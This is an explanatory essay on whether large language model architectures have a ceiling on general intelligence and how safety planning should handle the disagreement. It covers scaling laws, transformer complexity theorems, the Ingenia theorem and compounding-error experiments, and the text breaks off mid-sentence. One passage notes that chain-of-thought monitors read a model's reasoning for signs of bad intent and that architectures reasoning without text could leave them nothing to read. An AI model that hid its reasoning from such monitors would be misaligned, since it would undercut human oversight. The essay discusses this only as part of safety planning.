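# Planning AI Safety When Experts Disagree About the Limits of Current Architectures

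## What a limit on current AI architectures would mean for safety plans

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it concerns the systems that companies sell today, and some prepares for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. AI laboratories and governments have limited money and few specialists to divide between the two. How they should divide them seems to depend on whether the kind of AI that now dominates the industry can ever reach general intelligence, and experts disagree about that.

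Many researchers think current AI architectures cannot reach AGI. It is usually a mistake to conclude from this that preparing for AGI is premature, because the best-known critics attribute the limit to one design and expect a different design to overcome it.

### Language models, agents and scaling

The systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function predicts well which word comes next in a text. The model cannot predict the next word exactly. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, explains in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that it can instead give each possible word a probability, because the number of words is finite. To produce an answer, software picks a likely word, adds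 it to the text and runs the model again. Developers also train the model on people's ratings of its answers or, for programs and mathematical proofs, on the results of automatic checks.

Nearly all LLMs share one architecture, the transformer. An architecture is the fixed design of a network, and training only sets the parameters. Text passes through a stack of layers, and in each layer self-attention compares the words with one another, so the network can treat "bank" differently when "river" appears earlier in the sentence. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the number of successive computation steps behind each new word. A model can partly get around this by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers, because it reads that text back in and continues from it. Many arguments about limits depend on whether the model is allowed to do this. An agent is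 an LLM inside a program that lets it take actions, such as running code or opening web pages, and continue based on the results.

Scaling means making models better by adding parameters, data and computing power. Researchers have found that the prediction error *L* falls with computing power *C* roughly as *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to measurements. Doubling *C* multiplies the error by 2^(−*b*), whatever the starting value of *C*. If *b* were 0.05, each doubling would cut the error by about 3.4%, and halving the error would take about a million times the computing power. Optimists and pessimists can both cite this formula. Sarma and colleagues report that such laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and that the computing power behind leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Most of the dispute is about how prediction error relates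 to general intelligence, which is much less clear.

### Four kinds of ceiling claim

A ceiling claim is a claim that an AI architecture cannot exceed some level of ability, however much data or computing power its developers give it. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, quotes a clear example from LeCun and the computer scientist Jacob Browning, who say that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, even if it is trained "until the heat death of the universe". Saying that today's models make silly mistakes or that progress has slowed down is not a ceiling claim.

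Some ceiling claims are that a network of a given design could not carry out a certain task with any setting of its parameters. Researchers have proved several such claims about transformers, but each proof covers only the design that the theorem describes.

A second kind of limit concerns what a design can learn. Even if the right parameters exist, training on the available data may never find them. LeCun's case against LLMs is mostly of this kind. He holds that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action, because only then can the system plan. In his view, text does not supply such a model. Training on video the way LLMs train on text does not work well either, because nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive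 architecture (JEPA), learns a simplified representation that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and makes its predictions within that representation. A chapter on robots in the report of AAAI (2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, similarly argues that an agent that only watches the world through text or video cannot learn how to act in it.

Another possible limit is reliability, where a system can do a task but not dependably. LeCun argues that developers train a model on common questions, while users ask an endless variety of uncommon ones, on which a system that had looked brilliant can look stupid. Long tasks make this worse. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred steps without error about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and nothing catches them. A checker that catches most errors would raise that rate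 substantially.

Claims that nobody can get enough data or computing power fit the definition least well, because they allow that current architectures would succeed with enough of both. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Whether synthetic data can fill the gap is an open question.

The kind of limit being claimed matters a great deal for safety planning. A reliability limit, for instance, is poor protection against misuse. A system that succeeds one time in three is useless as an accountant, but an attacker who can use it for ten independent attempts will get in at least once about 98% of the time. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined.

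### Why a limit on one design is not a limit on AI

LeCun is again the clearest case. He has three objections to LLMs: they try to predict unpredictable detail, they lack world models, and nobody can train them on every question. In the same conversation, he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match humans in all domains. The objections are his reasons for building something else. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to do it, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The robotics chapter in the AAAI report describes what passive learning cannot do, but adds that so far there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to embodied agents at human level "or beyond".

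AI products also increasingly differ from the design being criticized. LeCun objects that a "pure" LLM produces one word after another without searching for the best answer. He grants that some current systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick among them. He finds this method primitive and says these systems are "no longer pure LLMs". If so, a limit on pure LLMs is only weak evidence of a limit on the systems companies sell.

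Current LLMs might also help researchers find the architecture that replaces them. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of the sceptical position, which holds that they could not, because inventing a better architecture takes conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make. If that is right, the successor has to wait for human researchers; otherwise, a ceiling on LLMs might delay AGI only briefly. The question is open, though the sceptical position has been harder to defend since February 2026, when OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model "instrumental in creating itself".

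### Three worlds, and what each asks of safety work

With gradual improvements, current architectures might reach human-level general ability and go beyond it (the continuation world). They might instead level off, and then either a different architecture later goes further (the replacement world) or nothing surpasses them for decades (the lasting-plateau world).

In the continuation world, safety researchers already have an early version of the system they will need to make safe. What they learn about today's models has a good chance of applying to that system, and they have little time to learn it. This world is the most favorable one for architecture-specific work, meaning safety work whose value depends on AI systems keeping their present design.

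Safety work designed for current architectures could lose much of its value if a different architecture replaces them. For example, some monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent. LeCun wants future systems to search for answers in an abstract representation instead of in language, and a monitor for such systems may have no text to read. Work that applies to any architecture, such as security, incident reporting or independent testing capacity, would keep most of its value. Timing is also a problem, because once current models level off, nobody can tell from that alone whether the successor is two years away or forty.

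If AI progress plateaus for good, preparation for AGI will mostly be of little use. The harms will come from widely available systems somewhat like today's, and the useful work will be on misuse, faulty deployment and ordinary regulation. Safety work specific to current architectures will remain useful because those architectures will still be in use. It would lose its value only if a different architecture replaced them.

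Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion differently, into three groups, the second of which they split.

| Group | What they expect | When | Policy that follows, per the RAND study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current architectures suffice, with incremental improvements | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s | Urgent safety investment; preparation for rapid social change |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Scaling helps, but AGI needs targeted new designs | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily; watch key indicators |
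| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | Deep learning hits fundamental limits | 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI; avoid the costs of overpreparing; fund diverse approaches |
| Economic sceptics | Technology may move fast, but the economy adopts it slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Separate ability from impact; respond to job losses as they appear |

The maximalists expect continuation and the paradigm shift advocates expect replacement. The economic sceptics address a different question, and their view is compatible with any of the three worlds. None of these groups represents the lasting plateau. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement continue, and they mention a long stagnation without developing the idea. The relaxed advice in the third row follows from the late date, so someone who thinks deep learning is a dead end but expects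 its successor in ten years has no reason to take it.

### Who holds which view

LeCun told an audience at Brown in April 2026 that hundreds of billions of dollars rest on the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS". He forecast that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in a March 2022 article that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and Sarma and colleagues place him at the sceptical end of the paradigm shift camp. According to Brookings in July 2025, Marcus thinks AI will need to bring back symbolic reasoning, the older method of working with explicit rules and logic. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*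 (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark in October as a criticism of the industry's fixation on LLMs. The remark implies that AGI is possible, so he too is criticising the current approach to building it.

On the other side, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. His prediction relies on a loop in which models that are good at coding and research help build the next generation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), says that Google co-founder Sergey Brin has named a target of "before 2030". It also includes a forecast of AGI in five to ten years given a few big breakthroughs beyond LLMs, so it is possible to expect AGI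 soon without believing that current architectures are enough.

Amodei's company sells LLMs and LeCun's is raising capital for the alternative, so both men have a financial stake in the debate. That makes their confidence weak evidence, but it is no reason to ignore them.

Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, made a much stronger claim. At a Harvard panel in September 2026, Archer said "I am p-zero on artificial general intelligence", meaning a probability of zero (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This rules out every architecture, not just current ones. Archer argued that forecasters of superintelligence ignore how science progresses, like the physicists of the 1700s who thought their field was nearly finished. That is a decent argument against confident forecasts, including a forecast of zero.

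People looking for opinion beyond a few famous names usually cite the survey that AAAI published in March 2025 with its report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to Brookings, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

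It is uncertain how many people the 76% represents, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on robots. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, warns about the resulting bias. If the AGI questions drew similar shares, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people, rather than the 361 it would represent if all 475 had answered. The answers also predate the frontier models of late 2025 and 2026.

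Even at face value, the result supports fewer conclusions than people draw from it. The question covered only one route, not whether or when another would work, or how dangerous any of this is. A separate survey of AI researchers in 2023, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, gave a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Someone could consistently give that estimate and doubt that the first route will work.

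### Deep uncertainty, and why waiting is a decision

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes. A company that insures houses against fire faces risk instead. Nobody knows which house will burn, but the company has records, and its actuaries broadly agree on the odds and on what a burnt house costs.

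The argument about AI architectures involves all of these disagreements. Forecasts range from Archer's probability of zero to Amodei's year or two. The two camps also use different models, and only one treats scaling laws as a guide to general ability. As for values, Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. They also found that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. They suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone will not settle the argument.

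Laboratories and governments that wait for experts to agree on whether current architectures have a limit are still acting as if one answer were the likely one, without having said which. A laboratory that waits still spends this year's budget on something, and a government that waits leaves its present rules in force. Brookings came close to arguing for such a wait in July 2025, when it said that AGI seemed remote, that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, and that there was "still plenty of time" to work on controlling superintelligence.

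Waiting for experts to agree is harmless only if a safety measure chosen at that point would work before the dangerous ability arrives. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, particularly from whether the resulting models cope with tasks unlike anything in their training. In the continuation world, agreement would then come very close to the arrival of the ability, because the evidence that would convince the sceptics is a system that has it. A measure that takes three years to start working would be about three years late. In a lasting plateau, the same delay does no harm and saves the money the measure would have cost.

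## What the theorems about transformers prove

If planners had a proof that current architectures cannot reach general intelligence, they would not have to wait for the results of a $10 billion training run. Several theorems resemble such a proof, but none gives planners a limit they can rely on. Most of the mathematics is sound, but each theorem covers a system or task that differs from the one planners are worried about. The theorems concern what a transformer can compute, what any method can learn from data, and what no algorithm can do at all.

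### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer that answers without a chain of thought performs no more successive steps on a long question than on a short one. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, analyse such transformers using circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps it needs if gates work in parallel.

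TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. Each gate may take any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length *n* (like *n*² or *n*³, not 2ⁿ). The theorem is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and about log *n* bits of precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers in one pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sketches the usual proof, which replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit that does the same arithmetic. Attention has to average *n* numbers, which requires majority gates. Because the number of layers does not grow with the input, the small circuits combine into one circuit of constant depth.

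Directed graph connectivity is the standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC⁰. The problem is to decide, from a list of one-way streets, whether a driver can get from A to B. A solver could work in rounds. In the first round it lists the pairs of junctions that are one street apart. In the second it joins those routes end to end, which covers journeys of two streets, and the third round covers journeys of four. A town with 1,000 junctions needs about 10 rounds, and a region with a million needs about 20. A network with a fixed number of layers can run only a limited number of rounds, so this method fails on a large enough map. Most complexity theorists believe that every other method such a network could use also fails.

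Nobody has proved that a one-pass transformer can't solve graph connectivity in general. Connectivity is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, so a one-pass transformer could solve it in general only if TC⁰ contained all of NL. That would surprise people, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ equals even P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

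These theorems can be extended into an argument that transformers have a ceiling. Planning a project or following a long argument resembles connectivity, because each step depends on the one before. If transformers cannot do this at scale, and if more data and parameters leave their depth constant, then scaling will not produce general intelligence. Early experiments gave this claim some support. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) cites tests in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on reasoning problems modelled on the theorems, and in which GPT-4 did worse as the chain of dependent steps got longer.

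Even for one-pass transformers, the theorem is a weaker constraint than it sounds. It rules out solving every case at every size, but it doesn't give a size at which a particular network starts to fail. If a network needed three layers for each doubling round and was wide enough to hold the intermediate results, a hundred layers would be enough for journeys of more than eight billion streets. Real networks may fail on much shorter journeys, but for reasons other than the theorem.

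### What chain of thought adds

The more serious problem with the ceiling claim is that most current LLMs write a chain of thought. How much this helps depends on how many words the model may write relative to the length of the input. The table combines Merrill and Sabharwal's results with results from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Length of the chain of thought | What the transformer can compute | Can it solve directed connectivity? |
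|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | No, unless TC⁰ contains NL |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ | No, unless TC⁰ contains NL |
| About *n* | Anything that a machine with finitely many states can decide in one reading of the input; nothing that needs much more than quadratic time | These theorems leave it open |
| About *n*² | Enough to run a linear-time search of the graph | Yes |
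| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P | Yes |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute | Yes |

For an input of 1,000 words, log *n* is about 10 and *n*² is a million, ignoring constant factors. So a few words of intermediate text add almost nothing to what a transformer can compute, while a long chain adds a great deal. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete reasoning problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

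The proof of the result about P makes a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one word that records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it works out the current symbol from these records. It adds up the past movements to find the machine's position, looks back to the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote. Because each step takes one word, a computation of polynomial length needs only a chain of polynomial length. An ordinary computer can in turn simulate the transformer in polynomial time, so transformers with chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P.

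This removes the ceiling in principle, but exceeding it takes more computation. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. Their construction also relies on an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. The reliance on idealised attention matters less than it did, because Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, which real models use, can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought can be arbitrarily long.

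All of these results are about whether some setting of the parameters would work, not whether training would find it. If no setting works, training cannot produce one, so the negative results also apply to trained models. The positive results may not, because nobody has shown that training on text and feedback leads a model to anything like the Turing machine construction. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. Chain of thought removes one reason to believe in a ceiling, but someone who thinks that LLMs learn the wrong things from text can accept every result in the table.

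Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts the best-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). He finds that a surprising number reduce to claims about what models can learn, even when they appear to claim something stronger. LeCun's argument about world models is one of these, because a large enough network could represent such a model.

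### The Ingenia theorem

The most ambitious formal result about learning is the "Ingenia theorem" in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). It is intended to prove that creating human-level cognition in a machine is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow astronomically as situations become more complex.

Dr Ingenia is an imaginary engineer working under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many samples as needed from a distribution *D*, where each sample pairs a situation *s* with something that a human might do in it. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

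Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. The fraction is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is one a human might show. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human in each situation, the program has to score only slightly above 1%. The margin *ε*(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. Ingenia may sometimes fail, as long as its probability of success obeys the same rule. The data contain no errors, a suitable program exists, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

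It seems hard to fail under such generous conditions. The proof that Ingenia must fail goes by way of another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. The solver of this problem receives samples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of bits and *y* is a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to find out which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could use it as follows:

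1. Feed the samples to Ingenia's method, as if they were situations and behaviours.
2. Test the program that comes out on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" otherwise.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance exists, Ingenia has no fast method. (The argument depends on the unproved but widely held assumption that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.)

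Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that such systems are at best "decoys". If they are right, the limit would apply to far more than transformers. LeCun's alternative would be as hopeless as the LLMs he criticizes, and planners would have a strong reason to expect a lasting plateau.

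The gap is in the first step of the procedure. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, while the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any process that a computer can run in polynomial time. A method could work well on human behaviour but fail on some of these processes, because human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

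Neither of the two ways to read the theorem supports the conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues draw. If *D* can be any distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every function that a fast program could compute, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, the conclusion would be important, but the proof does not establish it.

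Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The mathematics does not depend on the data coming from people, so the same reasoning implies that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The argument would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

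This seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AGI. The journal that published the theorem published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have answered it directly, though in 2026 van Rooij and Guest were still describing AI systems as decoys. The closest they come to an answer is a point Guerzhoy finds in the original paper and in a social media post by van Rooij, that *D* is not completely arbitrary because a polynomial-time process must be able to generate it. But that condition excludes very little. It allows data from a cryptographic hash function, whose input nobody can work out from its output, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

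A better defence, which Guerzhoy also considers, might be that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so some parts of human behaviour must be unlearnable. If the data include the intermediate steps people write down, the learner's task may become much easier. If the data leave those steps out, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, no learner can predict what someone will write in a code whose key is secret, and nobody would count that as a failure of intelligence.

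Any repair of the proof must also account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to learn some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks work well on photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. A method with the right bias for human behaviour might likewise succeed where a blind search would take too long to be practical. No one knows whether such a method exists, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

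In the later paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or the standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong. This is a good argument against the claim that nothing could feasibly create a human-level mind. It is weaker against the narrower claim about learning from data, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour and took far longer than any company can.

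Even a correct version of the theorem would be about how closely a system resembles humans, not how capable it is. A chess program can beat every human player without choosing the moves they would. Developers who train models on automatic checks of programs and proofs reward correct results, whether or not a person would have produced them. Someone trying to prevent cyberattacks has little reason to care whether the attacking software resembles a human mind.

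### Errors that no algorithm can avoid

Some impossibility theorems apply to everything that runs on a computer. The classic example is that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Suppose a model *H* could. Someone could then write a program *P* that runs *H* on *P* itself, then runs forever if *H* predicts that *P* will stop and stops if *H* predicts that *P* will run forever. *H* would therefore be wrong about *P*.

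Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. The general version uses a table with a row for every model on some list and a column for every question. It defines a task whose correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, whose correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. The argument does not depend on layers or training data, so improving either does not help. Some researchers have concluded that language models will always hallucinate (present false statements as true).

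The argument rules out a system that always answers and is always right. If *H* may also reply "I don't know", it can avoid ever being wrong by leaving some questions unanswered. The argument also doesn't show how often a model errs. *P* is a program built to defeat one particular model, and that model could be wrong about *P* but right about every question its users ask.

The main weakness of these theorems for safety planning is that they apply too broadly. They cover both transformers and whatever replaces them, so planners can't use them to decide whether to expect continuation, replacement or a lasting plateau. They also cover people, if human thought is computable. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that it is. As Guerzhoy describes the position, human thought may be a computation in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out.

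Penrose's view comes from a related theorem, whose history is a reason for caution. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas argued that human mathematicians can see truths that any such system misses, so no computer can match them. The essay *Paradigms for computation* asks how such rigorous and deep theorems could have been so misleading, now that computers are getting good at mathematics. A large part of the answer is that mathematicians try to prove one interesting statement at a time and rarely need what Gödel ruled out, which is a system that can prove them all. The blog Computational Complexity (2026), whose coverage of AI and mathematics is generally cautious, called AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points an impressive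 achievement. Gödel's theorem applied fully to that AI system but did not prevent it from finding the disproof.

Diagonal arguments set a limit on safety tools. For example, no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a user's files, because a program could run the checker on itself and delete the files if and only if the checker cleared it. Developers can work within this limit by rejecting every program that their checker cannot show to be safe, including some harmless ones. Changing the architecture will not remove the limit.

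A more promising idea is that computational hardness limits what a dangerous system could do. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that hardness is a sturdier basis than "intelligence" for thinking about what AI can and cannot do. This is partly right, because if breaking a well-designed code takes an astronomical number of steps, a more intelligent attacker cannot break it either. But hardness offers limited protection, because AI can be extremely useful on problems that are intractable in the worst case. *Computational Complexity* observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people expected if P equalled NP, which would make every problem with quickly checkable solutions quick to solve, while codes remain unbreakable. Criminals can benefit from AI in the same way, and they can also get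 around a code they cannot break by tricking someone into handing over the password.

### A checklist for planners

More theorems like these will appear. A planner who cannot follow a proof can still ask whether the result, if correct, should change a safety budget.

1. Which system does the theorem cover? A result about transformers that answer in one pass covers one component of today's products. A result about all algorithms covers the successor too, so it cannot be a reason to prefer one architecture or to expect a particular world.
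2. Does the theorem allow for tools and memory? An agent that cannot solve connectivity in its head can write a short program that does, run it, and save the result in a file. A limit on the network alone does not limit the agent.
3. Is the limit about the worst case or the typical case? The general problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest in NP. But as Guerzhoy notes, some versions are easy, such as the one in which each condition involves only two variables. The cases that matter in practice may all be of the easy sort. Theorems that exclude perfect accuracy also reveal little about a system that is right nearly every time, and how fast its remaining errors compound over a long task is a matter for experiment.
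4. Does the harm require the ability that the theorem excludes? Writing a convincing fraudulent email does not require solving connectivity on arbitrarily large maps, and breaking into a network requires one flaw that works, not a method that finds all of them. People who study the particular threat are better placed to answer this than the theorem's authors.

A theorem that passed on all four counts would justify spending less on preventing the harm in question, after some allowance for a possible flaw in the proof, but not on preventing other harms. None of the theorems about transformers, learning or computability passes. The closest candidate is the assumption that good encryption is hard to break, which nobody has proved.

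## What experiments show about limits, and how earlier limits fared

The theorems don't establish how fast a system's small errors add up over a long task. In 2025, several experiments seemed to show that these errors would make systems fail at long tasks. Most of those results turned out to depend on how the experimenters let the model work, and AI systems have since solved the best-known tests that looked like evidence of a limit. The systems are still weak at open-ended work that no program can check. This weakness is awkward for planners because both sides of the dispute can say they expected it.

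### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's simplest argument for a limit on LLMs is that their mistakes compound. An LLM is autoregressive, meaning that it builds on its own earlier words, including any mistakes. If it makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability *e*, it gets through *n* steps without one with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most-cited version of this argument to a paper that LeCun published in 2022. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people actually run.

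The table assumes an error rate of one in a thousand.

| Steps in the task | Success with one try per step | Success with a majority vote of three tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 97% |
| 100,000 | Effectively zero | 74% |

With voting, a step goes wrong only if at least two of the three tries are wrong. The probability of that is 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or about three in a million. Trying each step three times therefore takes a task of 10,000 steps from almost certain failure to very likely success. Errors still compound, and at a million steps a vote of three would succeed only about 5% of the time, but a vote of five would raise that to 99%.

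Miranda lists three assumptions behind LeCun's formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the system never recovers from them. Dropping the last assumption changes the result. Suppose a system goes off track with probability 0.001 per step but, once off track, gets back with probability 0.1 per step, perhaps because a proof checker rejects the bad line. It will be on track about 99% of the time, however long the task is. But a system cannot recover from an error that nothing detects, or from one that cannot be undone, such as a payment sent to the wrong account.

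But voting depends on errors being independent. If a model gives the same wrong answer to one step 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong about 65% of the time, and larger votes are wrong even more often. One such step can make the whole task fail, even if the model's average error rate is very low.

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, derives a similar exponential decay for a model that reasons along a single unbroken chain. Liao assumes, rather than derives, that each step loses a fixed share of the information that separates right conclusions from wrong ones, and concludes that long reasoning has to proceed in short segments with a reset between them. Even if the assumption is true, this is a fairly mild constraint on how engineers build agents.

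### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple brought long tasks to public attention in June 2025 with an experiment reported in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles whose size could be increased gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and eight need 255. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and restacking blocks.

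The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. Every model did well on small puzzles, but accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write less, although they were well under their token limits. Even giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

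*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, appeared within days. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. The models nearly always wrote a correct program, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that Apple's team had marked models as failures for not solving the river puzzle with six or more pairs, which has no solution if the boat holds three people.

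Lawsen's other explanation was that the models were running out of space, or were stopping early to save it. The evidence favors Shojaee and colleagues here. In a revised version they dropped the impossible river puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and the collapse remained. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped early to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves, and these lists contained mistakes. Lawsen estimates that 64,000 tokens have room for 12 or 13 disks, and concedes that the collapse comes well before that. Random slips were not the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues turned off the random element in DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, it still collapsed at eight disks.

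They also replied to the point about programs, saying that a student who uses software to solve an integral has not shown any understanding of calculus, and they wanted to measure understanding. That test is reasonable for their purpose but wrong for a safety planner, who needs to know what a system will do with all its tools available.

Later work partly supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) kept answers short by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. It still failed consistently on the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often repeating cycles of legal moves. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, however, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very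 few sequences of crossings work. Because size was a poor guide to difficulty, the point at which a model fails on one puzzle is weak evidence of where it will fail on another.

### How long a task can a model carry out?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula as LeCun, whose 2023 slides included one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", and draw a more optimistic conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it can finish with probability *s* has about

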